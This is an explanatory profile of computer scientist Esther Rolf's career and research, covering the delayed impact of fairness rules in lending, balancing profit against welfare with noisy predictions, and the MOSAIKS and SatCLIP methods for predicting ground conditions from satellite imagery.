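# Esther Rolf: career and research on fairness, training data and satellite imagery

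## Who is Esther Rolf, and what path led from Berkeley to Boulder?

Esther Rolf is a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder who works on machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples to make predictions. Rolf became an assistant professor there in 2024, after a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, and two years at Harvard. Rolf studies what happens to people over time when a lender or an agency applies a fairness rule to its decisions, and also uses satellite images to estimate conditions on the ground, such as income or forest cover, at low cost. Rolf also studies how the make-up of training data, the examples a model learns from, affects which people the model serves well. Rolf's CV, *Esther Rolf*, last updated on January 31, 2025, lists fourteen conference and journal articles, all written with co-authors.

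An example explains the main technical terms in this research. Suppose an aid agency wants to know which villages in a country are poorest, but its surveyors have visited only a few hundred. Each surveyed village is a training example, and its measured poverty level is its label. Features are the numbers that describe a village to the model, which in this case a computer derives from a satellite image. Researchers also call a set of these numbers an embedding. The model learns how features relate to labels in the surveyed villages, then predicts poverty in villages that have an image but no survey. SatML is short for this use of machine learning to predict conditions on the ground from satellite imagery.

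To grade the predictions, researchers hold back some of the surveyed villages and compare predictions with labels there. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the labels and their average)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model no better than guessing the average for every village. If a model's squared errors add up to 30 and those from guessing the average add up to 100, its R² is 0.7. A single R² for a whole country can hide the fact that a model works in towns but fails in the countryside, so researchers also count errors and outcomes for groups of people who share a race, a place or some other trait.

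### Princeton and Berkeley

Rolf graduated summa cum laude from Princeton in 2016 with a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering, then entered the doctoral program at Berkeley. A US National Science Foundation graduate fellowship and Berkeley's Stonebreaker Fellowship, both from 2016, supported the PhD, as did a Google PhD Fellowship from 2020. Benjamin Recht and Michael I. Jordan, who both work on the statistical theory behind machine learning, co-chaired the dissertation committee. The third member was Solomon Hsiang, who uses large datasets to study environmental and economic policy.

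The choice of mentors largely explains the range of Rolf's research topics. With Recht and Jordan, Rolf wrote papers on general questions of statistical learning, including one on the make-up of training data. In the acknowledgements of the dissertation, *Incorporating Intent, Impact, and Context for Beneficial Machine Learning* (2022), Rolf thanks Jordan for introductions to new fields and Recht for advice to look for "questions I can't get out of my head".

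Rolf came to work on fairness through Moritz Hardt, an informal mentor who chaired Rolf's qualifying exam. Hardt co-wrote the 2018 paper on lending that won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues. Rolf credits Hardt with teaching how to put social questions into mathematics and when to leave the mathematics aside. Hsiang and Joshua Blumenstock, who uses machine learning to target aid in poor countries, connected Rolf's work to policy and development. Hsiang had mentored Rolf from the start of the PhD and was a co-author of MOSAIKS, the team's method for reusing one set of satellite image features across many prediction tasks. Hsiang also led a fifteen-author team, including Rolf, that published a 2020 paper in *Nature* on how large-scale anti-contagion policies affected the COVID-19 pandemic.

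Rolf, Hardt, Blumenstock and four others won another best paper award in 2019, at a workshop on AI for social good, for work on balancing welfare against other goals. Near the end of the PhD, Rolf did two remote internships, one at Microsoft Research from May to July 2021, hosted by Nebojsa Jojic, and one at Google Research from November 2021 to January 2022, hosted by Fernando Diaz, Ben Packer and Alex Beutel. In 2022, Rolf published a paper with Jojic on uncertain labels and one with the Google hosts on how data from one source can affect a model's performance on particular groups.

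### Intent, impact and context

Rolf's dissertation uses the terms intent, impact and context to connect papers on lending rules, flying robots, satellite images and sampling. Intent covers the objectives and constraints that designers set for a system and the uses they consider valid. They can and should write this down before they build anything. Impact is how the system affects people and the environment once it is running, so someone has to measure or audit it. Context is everything about the setting that affects whether the impact matches the intent. It is hard to build into general methods because it means something different in every field.

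Rolf argues that harm can arise when impact differs from intent, and that neglecting context is part of the reason they differ. The introduction gives the example of models for diagnosing COVID-19. Their designers meant to help doctors, but reviewers judged that most of the published models had little or no clinical value.

The dissertation's example of humanitarian aid shows a second distinction, between an algorithm and a system. An agency uses satellite images to predict which places are poor and sends aid accordingly. The algorithm is the model and its training. Its designers decide, for instance, whether to aim for the best average accuracy over a whole region or the best accuracy in the worst-served part of it. The system also includes how surveyors measured poverty and where they went, whether aid goes to individuals or groups, and how a predicted poverty level becomes a sum of money.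 Even if the model does well on the accuracy measure its designers chose, the aid can miss the people who need it because of a decision that no one considered part of the machine learning.

Rolf returns to the example in the closing chapter to connect the parts of the thesis. Suppose the agency cares about both education and health. Part I, on intent and impact, includes a method for balancing such goals when the agency has only predicted scores. Better predictions would let the agency achieve a wider range of results, but they require more survey data, and surveys use money the agency could otherwise give away. To split the budget sensibly, the agency has to know how much the extra data will improve accuracy. Part II addresses that kind of question, treating training data as a form of context that can be analyzed mathematically. Rolf leaves the combined problem to future research.

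Part II also contains a chapter on post-estimation smoothing, which Rolf developed with Jordan and Recht. The method improves finished predictions by averaging them across examples that are close in time or place. Part III has two chapters on applications. The first is on robotic source seeking, in which a quadcopter with a radiation sensor follows a flight plan that rules out unlikely locations step by step until it finds the strongest source. The second presents MOSAIKS.

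Rolf declines to give absolute definitions of the framework's three terms (intent, impact and context), arguing that they depend on the domain. The theorems and experiments in the separate chapters would stand without these terms, so the framework is better read as a checklist for designers than as a theory that could turn out false. It also has a gap, which Rolf notes in a footnote. A system may do exactly what its makers intended, and the intention itself may be harmful. The chapter on unintended harms does not cover such systems.

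### Harvard and Boulder

Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society named Rolf a "Rising Star in AI for Social Good" in 2021, and Rolf was a postdoctoral fellow there and at the Harvard Data Science Initiative from 2022 to 2024. Conservation became a larger part of Rolf's work. Rolf helped organize a 2022 workshop on AI-assisted decisions in conservation, and later wrote with Lucia Gordon, Milind Tambe and Andrew Davies about estimating tree height in African savannas. MOSAIKS won a United Nations prize in 2023. On the center's profile page, *Esther Rolf*, Rolf hopes to contribute in the long run to systems that are "effective, data-efficient, and beneficial for all".

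Rolf moved to Boulder in the fall of 2024, though one of the university's profile pages, *Esther Rolf*, is out of date and still lists Rolf as a current Harvard fellow. Rolf's first courses there were a seminar on geospatial and statistical machine learning and, in spring 2025, the graduate course in machine learning. Two PhD students, Livia Betti and Arjun Rao, started in 2024. Betti is first author of *Mapping on a Budget* (2025), which is about where to collect data when money is short, a question close to the one the dissertation left open. Rao and Rolf wrote *Using Multiple Input Modalities Can Improve Data-Efficiency and O.O.D. Generalization for ML* (2025), which is about adding other kinds of input to satellite images so that a model needs fewer labels and performs better on places unlike those it was trained on (out-of-distribution, or "O.O.D.").

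Rolf has since taken on other roles. ESIIL, a laboratory for environmental data science, lists Rolf as its AI and machine learning lead. AcademicJobs' *Esther Rolf*, a third-party profile, dates that post to 2025 and lists Rolf as scientific director of the Togo Data Lab since 2024. It also credits Rolf with a best student paper award at a 2025 workshop on remote sensing but does not identify the paper. *Cultivating Data Science Capacity in Africa*, an award notice from UC Santa Barbara, reports $23,590 from UC Berkeley toward piloting a data lab in Togo, in a collaboration that also develops MOSAIKS. The award's principal investigator is Robert Heilmayr. Rolf's CV lists fellowships but no research grants.

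Rolf has also become a regular organizer of the workshop on machine learning for remote sensing at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR lists Rolf among ten organizers for 2025, and ICLR (2026) lists Rolf first of eight for the meeting in Brazil on April 27, 2026.

### How machine learning should be done

Rolf was already commenting on the field as a whole in the last chapter of the dissertation. Rolf writes that researchers mostly measure progress by scores on benchmarks, the standard datasets that everyone tests on, and that widening the system under study would bring a different kind of progress. Rolf also weighs the energy that large models consume against their possible environmental benefits, and favors simple, efficient models partly because more people can use and audit them. The chapter also includes a warning about Rolf's own line of work. Money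 spent on predicting poverty can't be spent on reducing it, and a government with passable predictions may stop paying for more informative surveys.

Rolf makes her fullest case against benchmarks in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik et al., 2024), a paper she wrote with ten others. It contrasts methods-driven and application-driven research. In the first, researchers design a general algorithm and show that it beats earlier ones on familiar benchmarks. Three of these benchmarks (ImageNet, MS COCO and OpenAI Gym) received a total of 26,000 citations in 2023. In the second, researchers start from a real problem, work with the people who have it to define success, and design the method and the test to suit.

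Labeling land cover in satellite images and identifying animals in photographs are both image classification, but they have different requirements. A land-cover method has to be efficient enough to run over huge areas, while an ecologist counting animals may need to know how uncertain each identification is. Accuracy scores measure neither efficiency nor uncertainty. They can also mislead, because researchers usually set aside test examples at random. With maps, this leaves test points right beside training points, where prediction is easy, so a model can score very well and then fail in a region outside its training data. Rolf made the same point for a seminar at Boulder, *Geospatial Machine Learning: Data-Focused Algorithm Design, Development and Evaluation*, and added that decisions based on such models may be unfair.

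Rolnick and colleagues say that machine learning conferences often reject this kind of work. Reviewers complain that the datasets are unfamiliar or that the method is too simple, and some reason that if it worked so well "someone must have done it before". The researchers ask conferences to recruit reviewers who know the application, and hiring committees to accept fewer publications, since collecting data in the field takes time. They also want students to take at least one project from framing the problem to putting the result into use.

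The strongest objection to application-driven work is that it has limited reach. People working on other problems may learn nothing from a method that closely fits one problem, and machine learning conferences exist to publish work that applies more widely. Rolnick and colleagues agree that some papers are too narrow and belong in the journals of the field they serve, but they also point to methods that proved useful beyond their original application. For example, Fourier neural operators were first used to solve the equations of fluid flow and now help sharpen climate data and predict the properties of materials.

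This reply is only partly convincing. The examples are successes chosen in hindsight, and the paper neither counts the application-driven methods that never spread beyond their original use nor compares such methods with those developed on benchmarks. For its claim that simple random forests (collections of decision trees) beat the Vision Transformer on many remote sensing problems, it cites the original Vision Transformer paper but no head-to-head test. The argument about evaluation is stronger, because a test that ignores how people will use a model is a bad test whether or not the method proves useful elsewhere. Evaluation was still an issue at the 2026 workshop, whose theme, according to ML4RS's *Machine Learning for Remote Sensing*, was "publication to practice". One invited talk was titled "The Benchmark-Reality Chasm for Geospatial Foundation Models in Flood Applications"; foundation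 models are large models trained once for many uses.

Rolnick and colleagues raise another difficulty themselves. If applications steer research, somebody has to choose them and decide what counts as a solution, and some uses of machine learning do harm. The paper largely leaves this aside and refers readers to other work. Rolf's dissertation had discussed it in more depth, quoting the political scientist Virginia Eubanks on how political contests are about values and conflicting interests as well as information. A later paper that cites Rolnick and colleagues adds "responsible" to "application-driven" in its title: *Position: We Need Responsible, Application-Driven (RAD) AI Research* (2025).

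## When do fairness rules help the people they are meant to protect?

A lender that wants to treat two groups fairly has to decide what to make equal. Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same selection rate, which is the share of people who receive a favorable decision, such as a loan. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Rolf's dissertation explains that someone might prefer equal opportunity because a lender could satisfy demographic parity by picking borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other.

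Both rules concern only the moment of decision. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Liu, Dean, Rolf, Max Simchowitz and Moritz Hardt, used a simple model of lending to study whether borrowers are better off some time later. It found that either rule can leave the group it protects better off, unchanged or worse off.

### One round of lending

Everyone in the model has a credit score, and a higher score means a better chance of repaying. The bank sets a cutoff for each group and lends to the people above it. The fairness rules generally require separate cutoffs, though these may face legal challenges. When a borrower repays, the bank makes a profit and the borrower's score rises, while a default loses the bank money and lowers the score. The model covers only one round of lending.

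For a borrower who repays with probability ρ, the expected results of a loan are:

Bank's gain: u = u₊ρ + u₋(1 − ρ)

Change in the borrower's score: Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

Here u₊ and c₊ are the gains from repayment, and u₋ and c₋ are the losses from default, written as negative numbers. The bank's utility is its expected gain from all its loans, and it chooses the cutoffs that make this as large as the fairness rule allows. For each group, Liu and colleagues track the average change in score, Δμ:

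Δμ = sum over all scores of (share of the group with that score) × (chance of a loan at that score) × Δ

People who get no loan are counted as having no change in score. A policy does active harm to a group if Δμ, the group's average change in score, is negative. It does relative harm if Δμ is lower than it would be if the bank maximized profit, even if the average score rises.

In the paper's simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, so the average change for a borrower with repayment probability ρ is Δ = 225ρ − 150. Borrowers gain on average if their chance of repaying is above 2/3. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan profits on average only if that chance is above 4/5. Between 2/3 and 4/5, the average loan helps the borrower but loses the bank money.

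In a hypothetical group, 20% of people repay a loan with probability 0.9, 20% with probability 0.7 and 60% with probability 0.5. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

| Selection rate | Who gets loans | Average score change |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everyone at 0.9 | +10.5 |
| 40% | Everyone at 0.9 and 0.7 | +12 |
| 72% | The same, plus about half of those at 0.5 | 0 |
| 100% | Everyone | −10.5 |

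Plotting the last column against the first gives the group's outcome curve. The curve rises to a peak and then falls, because each further loan goes to someone less likely to repay. A profit-seeking bank stops at a selection rate of 20%. The group does better at rates between 20% and 44%, but suffers relative harm above 44% and active harm above 72%.

### How a rule moves the bank along the curve

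Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-seeking bank cannot do active harm if every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. This condition holds in the example because 4/5 is more than 2/3. It's reasonable for an ordinary loan, where the bank risks the whole sum to earn the interest, but it would fail for a lender that makes money on loans that leave people worse off.

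A fairness rule moves the bank to a different point on the curve, and how far depends on the other group and the relative sizes of the two. Suppose that 80% of a second group repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5. Without the rule, the bank lends to 80% of this group. Demographic parity requires it to lend to the same share of each group. If the first group is only 10% of the population, the bank accepts some losses there to keep its good customers in the second group. It lends to 80% of both, and the first group's average score falls by 3 points. If the first group is 30% of the population, those losses are too large, so the bank lends to 40% of both, which is the best possible share for the first group.

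Under the general theorem, demographic parity does active harm when the protected group is a small enough part of the population and lending to it at the other group's usual rate would lower its average score. A similar result holds for equal opportunity, and neither rule is always safer than the other. If the first group made up 10% of the population, equal opportunity would raise its selection rate to about 85%, and its average score change would be −4.8, slightly worse than under demographic parity.

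Equal opportunity has an advantage over demographic parity in one kind of case. Suppose two groups' scores have the same distribution, except that one group's are lower by a fixed amount, and the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score. If lending to everyone above the lower group's average would raise that group's scores, equal opportunity helps the group whenever demographic parity does, and also in some cases where demographic parity harms it.

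Equal opportunity can also lead to too few loans. Unlike demographic parity, it can make the bank lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. This can happen when scores vary widely within the group and a few members with excellent scores account for most of its likely repayers. The bank may then already approve a larger share of repayers there than in the other group, so it has to lend less there to comply with the rule.

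### The credit score simulation

Liu and colleagues tested the three policies on a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. They compared Black borrowers, who made up 18% of the population, with white borrowers, who made up 82%.

Demographic parity did active harm to Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one. Equal opportunity did no active harm at either ratio, and at the lower one it left Black borrowers with about the same expected score change as profit-seeking did. At a ratio of ten, the bank profits only from people with at least a 91% chance of repaying, so it turns away many who would benefit from a loan, and a rule that makes it lend more can help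 many of them.

This simulation uses real credit scores and defaults, but it assumes the 75-point gain and 150-point loss, and no bank made loans as part of it. The results are evidence that the harmful case can arise with realistic credit scores, but they don't show that demographic parity has harmed Black borrowers anywhere.

### What if rejection hurts?

In the model, a rejection does no harm on average. Liu and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that a denied application may lower a real credit score, but by much less than a default would. They add that wrongful rejections appear in the model as a growing gap between the groups. They also show how to include harm from rejection, and their results still hold as long as the profit-seeking bank doesn't lower the group's average score.

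That proviso matters. Suppose that a rejection lowers a person's credit score by 50 points. A loan to someone with an even chance of repaying still lowers their score by 37.5 points on average, but refusing the loan now lowers it by more. In the invented group, the average change becomes −29.5 at a selection rate of 20% and −10.5 at 100%. Lending to everyone was the most harmful policy in the table, and it is now the least harmful. The warning about too many loans therefore depends on rejection doing little harm. That may be true of credit scores, but someone who can't borrow to repair a car may lose their job even if their score stays the same.

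The case against fairness rules is also weaker when the bank underestimates a group's scores, because it then lends that group too little under any of the three policies. This leaves more room to improve on profit-seeking, so fairness rules help in a wider range of cases. Liu and colleagues prove this and say that anyone arguing for or against such rules should take such errors into account.

Finally, the model assumes that someone knows how a loan changes a borrower's score. Liu and colleagues accept that their conclusions depend on this, but argue that a bank with this knowledge could directly maximize the protected group's average improvement, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up, instead of following a fairness rule. The bank would lend up to the peak of the outcome curve, or stop earlier if it reached that limit. In the invented group, the peak is at 40%, where the losses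 on the 0.7 borrowers cancel the whole profit from the 0.9 borrowers. If the bank will give up only half of that profit, it stops at 30%, and the average gain is 11.25 points instead of 12.

### Making welfare an explicit goal

This alternative led to the next project. In the dissertation, Rolf asks whether designers who have a model of people's welfare could make welfare one of the system's goals. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how to do this when nobody can measure welfare exactly. The team included all five researchers who wrote the 2018 paper, along with Joshua Blumenstock and the economist Daniel Björkegren.

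Each person has two scores: the profit from selecting that person, and the resulting change in welfare. The decision-maker picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and selects everyone for whom

(1 − α) × profit + α × welfare ≥ 0

The weight α runs from 0, where only profit counts, to 1, where only welfare counts. Varying α traces the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no other policy gives both more profit and more welfare. The frontier is curved, so the first gains in welfare reduce profit only a little, and later gains reduce it more and more.

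For the earlier borrowers, profit can be measured in multiples of what a repaid loan earns, and welfare in credit score points. A borrower with a 0.7 chance of repaying has an expected profit of −0.5 and an expected change in welfare of +7.5, and gets a loan once α, the weight on welfare, reaches 1/16. For a borrower with a 0.5 chance, both values are negative, so no value of α leads to a loan.

In practice both scores are predictions. Rolf and colleagues prove that putting predictions into the formula is still the best way to use them if they are calibrated, meaning that people with the same pair of predicted scores have those values on average. Even without calibration, the shortfall in the weighted total is at most (1 − α) times the average error in the profit score plus α times the average error in the welfare score. Errors in the welfare score can therefore reduce the total more when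 the decision-maker gives welfare more weight.

An experiment on abalone, a shellfish, showed how inaccurate the predictions can get before the method fails. Profit depended on meat and shell, and welfare on age, since harvesting older animals is more sustainable. With 33 training examples, 1% of the full set, the method still produced a useful range of trade-offs between profit and welfare. With 16, the welfare predictions were so poor that giving welfare any weight reduced welfare.

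The second experiment used 39,817 YouTube videos. View counts stood in for profit, and the welfare score came from another team's model, which estimated how likely a video was to promote a debunked conspiracy theory. Giving up 0.1% of the maximum engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. At α = 0.8, raising quality by a further 0.3% reduced engagement by 5.2%. Rolf and colleagues checked the curve against 541 hand-labeled videos and found similar trade-offs. They note that this check is probably optimistic, because the conspiracy model was trained on those same videos. The experiment also reused existing view counts, so it doesn't show how viewers would react to different recommendations.

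The 2020 paper also connects this method to fairness rules. For any bank that maximizes profit under exact or approximate demographic parity, some set of welfare scores would produce the same decisions. Those scores are zero or positive for everyone in the disadvantaged group and zero or negative for everyone in the advantaged group. A stricter rule corresponds to a larger weight on welfare. This helps explain the harm in the 2018 model, because demographic parity in effect counts a loan to a disadvantaged borrower as a benefit even when the borrower will probably default.

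Stating openly what counts as welfare makes such assumptions easier to challenge, but Rolf and colleagues acknowledge that their method shifts much of the difficulty to defining and predicting welfare. The method also adds up individual welfare scores, so a policy that helps a few people a lot can score as well as one that helps many people a little.

### Later work on delayed impact

*The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) counts the 2018 paper among the earliest technical work on how fairness develops over time. Gohar, Tang and colleagues have since surveyed the topic in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024).

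Much of this work goes beyond a single round of lending. Liu and colleagues had justified studying one round by arguing that designers usually review a system after a set period, and that the wider economy may matter more than the bank's choices over longer periods. Other researchers have simulated those longer periods, and Google's *ML-fairness-gym* provides software for doing so, with lending as an example. In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), demographic parity at first harmed the advantaged group, but both groups ended up better off. With no fairness rule, the advantaged group pulled ahead and the other stagnated. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), however, gaps in credit scores persisted even under fair models. These simulations rest on different assumptions about how borrowers change, so they don't settle whether short-term harm usually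 fades.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) addresses the need to know how decisions affect people with an algorithm called ELF. It learns from records of past applicants, which include the old model's predictions and a later outcome, such as each person's savings rate after two years. ELF estimates a new model's effect by reweighting those outcomes. If the old model had a 50% chance of making a certain prediction about an applicant and the new one has an 80% chance, that applicant's outcome is given a weight of 1.6. ELF trains a new model on part of the records and tests it on the rest. If the test can't establish with enough confidence that the protected group's average outcome will reach a chosen level, ELF returns "No Solution Found". The user sets the acceptable risk of a harmful model, for example 5%.

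The guarantee requires the old model to have made its predictions partly at random, because its records contain no evidence about predictions it never made. A bank with a strict cutoff, like the one in the 2018 model, would have no records of loans to people just below the cutoff. The guarantee also requires the world to stay the same between collecting the data and using the new model, which is a demanding assumption when outcomes take years to arrive.

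Researchers still disagree about how far short-term and long-term fairness conflict. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) concludes that the two may be reconcilable. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) stresses that the choice of objective strongly affects long-term inequality. It also cites the 2018 paper as showing that fairness rules can hurt disadvantaged groups by keeping them from building a credit history. That can happen under equal opportunity, but the 2018 paper mainly warns about the harm from giving a group too many loans, which is also the harm in its simulation.

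The closest successor to the 2018 paper is *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, November 2026). It uses the same source of credit data and much the same model, still with one round of score changes, but examines whether fairness costs the lender money. A borrower just below the lender's cutoff is a slightly bad risk today. If that borrower gets a loan and repays it, their score rises and they become a good customer next time. A lender that ignores fairness misses these future customers.

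In their simulation, repayment added 75 points, default took away 150 and rejection took away 50. The fairness goal was to lower the rejection rate of the worse-off group. For every policy that gave this goal less than about 19% of the total weight, some fairer policy was at least as good for both the lender and that group, and better for at least one of them. Moving to the fairer policy lowered the cutoff for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left the cutoff for white applicants unchanged. The advantage disappeared when the goal was instead to close the gap between the groups' rejection rates, because the lender then also raised the cutoff for white applicants and lost more on this larger group than it gained on the other.

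Valdrighi and colleagues also found a case in which the lender's results improved because borrowers were worse off. They assumed scores could only fall, and judged the lender by the accuracy of its decisions instead of by its profit. Giving fairness a little weight led to more loans for Black applicants, more defaults and lower scores. The lender's accuracy then rose because rejecting more of these applicants was now correct.

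## How can satellite images be turned into predictions cheaply?

Before MOSAIKS, a team that wanted to map house prices from satellite images would usually train a deep neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable numbers, for that one task. The team had to obtain and store the images, tune the network and pay for specialized processors. Another team interested in forests would then repeat most of this work on the same images. Rolf, Proctor and colleagues (2021) argued in *A generalizable and accessible approach to machine learning with global satellite imagery* that the expense and effort excluded many of the people who would benefit most, such as officials in poor countries who want to track water pollution or illegal land use.

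MOSAIKS splits the work in two. One group turns every image into features once, before anyone has decided what to predict. Other users download the features as a table and fit a simple model to their own labels. The name stands for Multi-task Observation using Satellite Imagery and Kitchen Sinks, after "random kitchen sinks", an earlier method by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht that the team adapted.

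### How MOSAIKS works

Each image covers about one square kilometer and has 256 × 256 pixels. A computer turns it into features as follows:

1. It picks 8,192 small patches at random from the whole collection of images. A patch is 3 × 3 pixels, or about 12 meters across on the ground.
2. It slides a patch over the image. At every position it multiplies the patch and the image pixel by pixel and adds up the products, which gives a high number where the two look alike.
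3. It shifts each of these sums by a fixed constant and replaces negative results with zero.
4. It averages the results over the whole image to get one feature, then repeats the process with the other patches.

In symbols, the feature from patch k is:

x_k = average over all positions of max(0, p_k · w + b)

Here p_k is the patch, w is the part of the image under it and b is the constant. The sliding step is a convolution, so these are called random convolutional features. *Global high-resolution estimates of the UN Human Development Index*, which uses MOSAIKS features, gives the example of a feature whose patch came from a city, which might show how urban an image is, and one whose patch came from farmland, which might show how agricultural it is.

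The user looks up the features for the places where they have labels and fits a ridge regression. This predicts each label as a weighted sum of the features, with the weights β chosen to minimize:

sum of (label − prediction)² + λ × sum of β²

The second term penalizes large weights. Without it, a model with 8,192 weights could fit a few hundred labels perfectly but predict badly elsewhere. The user sets λ, the strength of the penalty, by testing different values on held-back data. The user then applies the weights to places that have features but no labels.

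### Why random patches can work

MOSAIKS uses untrained patches as its filters, whereas a deep network learns its filters from labels. This approach relies on the theory that a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions can approximate almost any well-behaved function, much as a sum of waves can approximate a curve. Whole images would require too many of these functions, because a 256 × 256 color image has 2^196,608 possible subsets of pixel values that might interact. Rolf and colleagues therefore assumed that most of the useful information is in small neighborhoods of pixels.

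This assumption suits satellite images. A tree or a car fills only a few pixels. Satellites photograph the ground from directly above at a constant distance, so a house looks much the same in every image, while in ordinary photographs it may be near, far or at an angle. Many labels are also averages or totals. For example, the forest cover of a square kilometer is the average forest cover of its parts, so averaging over the image loses little information.

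The averaging also lets users apply the weights to part of an image, so they can predict in more detail than their labels provide. With one forest-cover label per image, predictions explained 54% of the variation within images when the team divided each image into 4 parts, and 32% when they divided it into 1,024.

### Accuracy and cost

Rolf and colleagues first tested MOSAIKS in the continental United States, where good labels are plentiful. They sampled 100,000 images and held back 20,000 for the final test, though some tasks had fewer labels. They report results for all seven tasks they tried.

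| Task | R² in the US | Fall in R² far from training data | R² worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 0.91 | at most 10% | 0.85 |
| Nighttime lights | 0.85 | at most 10% | 0.49 |
| Population density | 0.72 | 10% | 0.62 |
| Elevation | 0.68 | 49% | 0.45 |
| Road length | 0.53 | 33% | – |
| House price | 0.52 | 35% | – |
| Income | 0.45 | 19% | – |

The team also trained a common deep network, ResNet-18, on the same images and labels. The network's R² was on average 0.04 higher than that of MOSAIKS. The gap was largest for elevation, at 0.12, and MOSAIKS did slightly better on house prices. The network took 7.9 hours per task on a cloud processor, or about 55 hours for all seven. MOSAIKS took less than three hours for all seven, with under two hours to compute the features and then 6.8 minutes per task on a ten-core workstation. The paper also reports that MOSAIKS was 250 to 10,000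 times faster, but this leaves out the time spent computing the features. ResNet-18 is a fairly small network, so the test doesn't show how MOSAIKS compares with the best model a well-funded team could build.

Combining the features from MOSAIKS and ResNet-18 raised R² by 0.01 or less on most tasks. Rolf and colleagues take this as a sign that there is a limit to how well satellite images can predict each outcome, because some causes aren't visible from orbit. About half the variation in incomes and house prices remained unexplained, and tax policies and school districts, for example, don't show up in images. MOSAIKS also couldn't reliably tell land above 3,000 meters from land at 2,400 to 3,000 meters that looked similar.

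The third column of the table comes from a test of predictions far from the training data. The team divided the country into a checkerboard, trained on the black squares and tested on the white ones. The figures are for squares 16 degrees wide for the first four tasks and 4 degrees wide for the others, whose accuracy mostly leveled off beyond that width. MOSAIKS beat simple interpolation, which estimates a value from nearby labels, on five of the seven tasks. The exceptions were elevation and, at short distances, house prices. Elevation changes gradually, so interpolation reached an R² of 0.95 with small squares.

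The worldwide test used about 423,000 locations and 2,048 features. Accuracy was lower on all four tasks, which the team partly attributes to uneven images and labels. The team also tested how well MOSAIKS could reproduce the answers to 12 questions from a US census survey that costs over $200 million a year. The average R² was 0.34, but it was only 0.06 for the share of income that households spend on rent.

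Users also need fewer labels for some tasks than for others. With 500 labels, MOSAIKS kept 87% of its full accuracy on forest cover but only 28% on income. The income result matters for poverty mapping, which predicts something close to income and has few labels to train on.

The team put a worldwide table of features online for anyone to use. Rolf, Proctor and colleagues (2020) say in the preprint of the same paper that the table comes from 2019 images by the company Planet Labs. Because it covers only one year, it can't show change over time on its own. The project won a United Nations prize in 2023.

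### Are satellite images just another kind of photograph?

MOSAIKS worked partly because its designers took advantage of how satellite images differ from photographs. Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) extended this argument to the whole field in *Mission Critical*, an ICML paper led by Rolf and Hannah Kerner. They argue that researchers too often "lift and shift" methods built for photographs and should treat satellite data as a distinct modality, a kind of data that needs its own methods, as text and sound do.

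Satellite images differ from ordinary photographs in several practical ways. A photograph has three color channels, while the Sentinel-2 satellites record 13, some of them outside visible light. Objects of interest range from trees less than a meter wide to forests that stretch for kilometers. In most image datasets each label describes one picture, but a label from a surveyed field is tied to a place and a date, so researchers can pair it with many different images. Users often want a prediction for every pixel on a map, and at a resolution of 10 meters the world's land has nearly 1.5 trillion pixels, so even an accurate model may be useless if it is slow. People also have no clear way to opt out of images of their land.

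The evidence that tailored methods do better is good but selective. Rolf and colleagues cite a small network, designed to ignore an image's orientation, that beat a larger standard network at mapping land cover. They also cite a study in which initial training on satellite data improved results by up to 18% over initial training on photographs. But they acknowledge that models trained on photographs have worked well on some satellite tasks after further training.

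### Features from coordinates alone

With MOSAIKS, someone still has to process an image of every place. A location encoder avoids this by turning latitude and longitude directly into features. Raw coordinates are awkward inputs because a model may treat two points just on either side of the 180° meridian as far apart (Kiv and Wang 2026, *Do Location Encoders Capture Spatial Effects?*).

*Geographic Location Encoding with Spherical Harmonics and Sinusoidal Representation Networks* (Rußwurm, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023), which Rolf co-wrote and which appeared at ICLR in 2024, proposed a location encoder designed for a globe. The encoder describes a location by its values on a set of spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on the surface of a sphere. A setting called L controls how fine the patterns can get, with 100 patterns at L = 10 and 1,600 at L = 40. A small neural network built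 from sine functions then combines the values. The harmonics and the network each did well alone but worked best together.

The encoder still has to learn what places are like. Klemmer, Rolf and colleagues (2023), in *SatCLIP*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, trained it on 100,000 Sentinel-2 images spread almost evenly over the world's land. One network turns a location into 256 features, and another does the same for an image. Training raises the similarity between each location and its own image and lowers it for the other images in the batch. For location i, the error to be reduced is:

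−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) ÷ sum over all images j of exp(s_ij / τ) ]

Here s_ij is the similarity between location i and image j, and τ is a scaling constant. In a batch of three, if s/τ is 2 for the right image and 0 for the others, the error is 0.24. If s/τ is the same for all three, the error is 1.10. The full training objective also compares each image with the locations. After training, users can enter coordinates and get features without images or a specialized processor.

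SatCLIP did best on seven of nine tasks. Its R² was 0.88 for elevation and 0.82 for population density, compared with 0.21 and 0.46 for MOSAIKS features. Part of the gap may come from differences in set-up, because the original MOSAIKS study got 0.45 and 0.62 worldwide using ridge regression, while Klemmer and colleagues used small neural networks. SatCLIP did no better than another model, GeoCLIP, on US incomes and clearly worse on Californian house prices. GeoCLIP was trained on Flickr photographs, many of them American.

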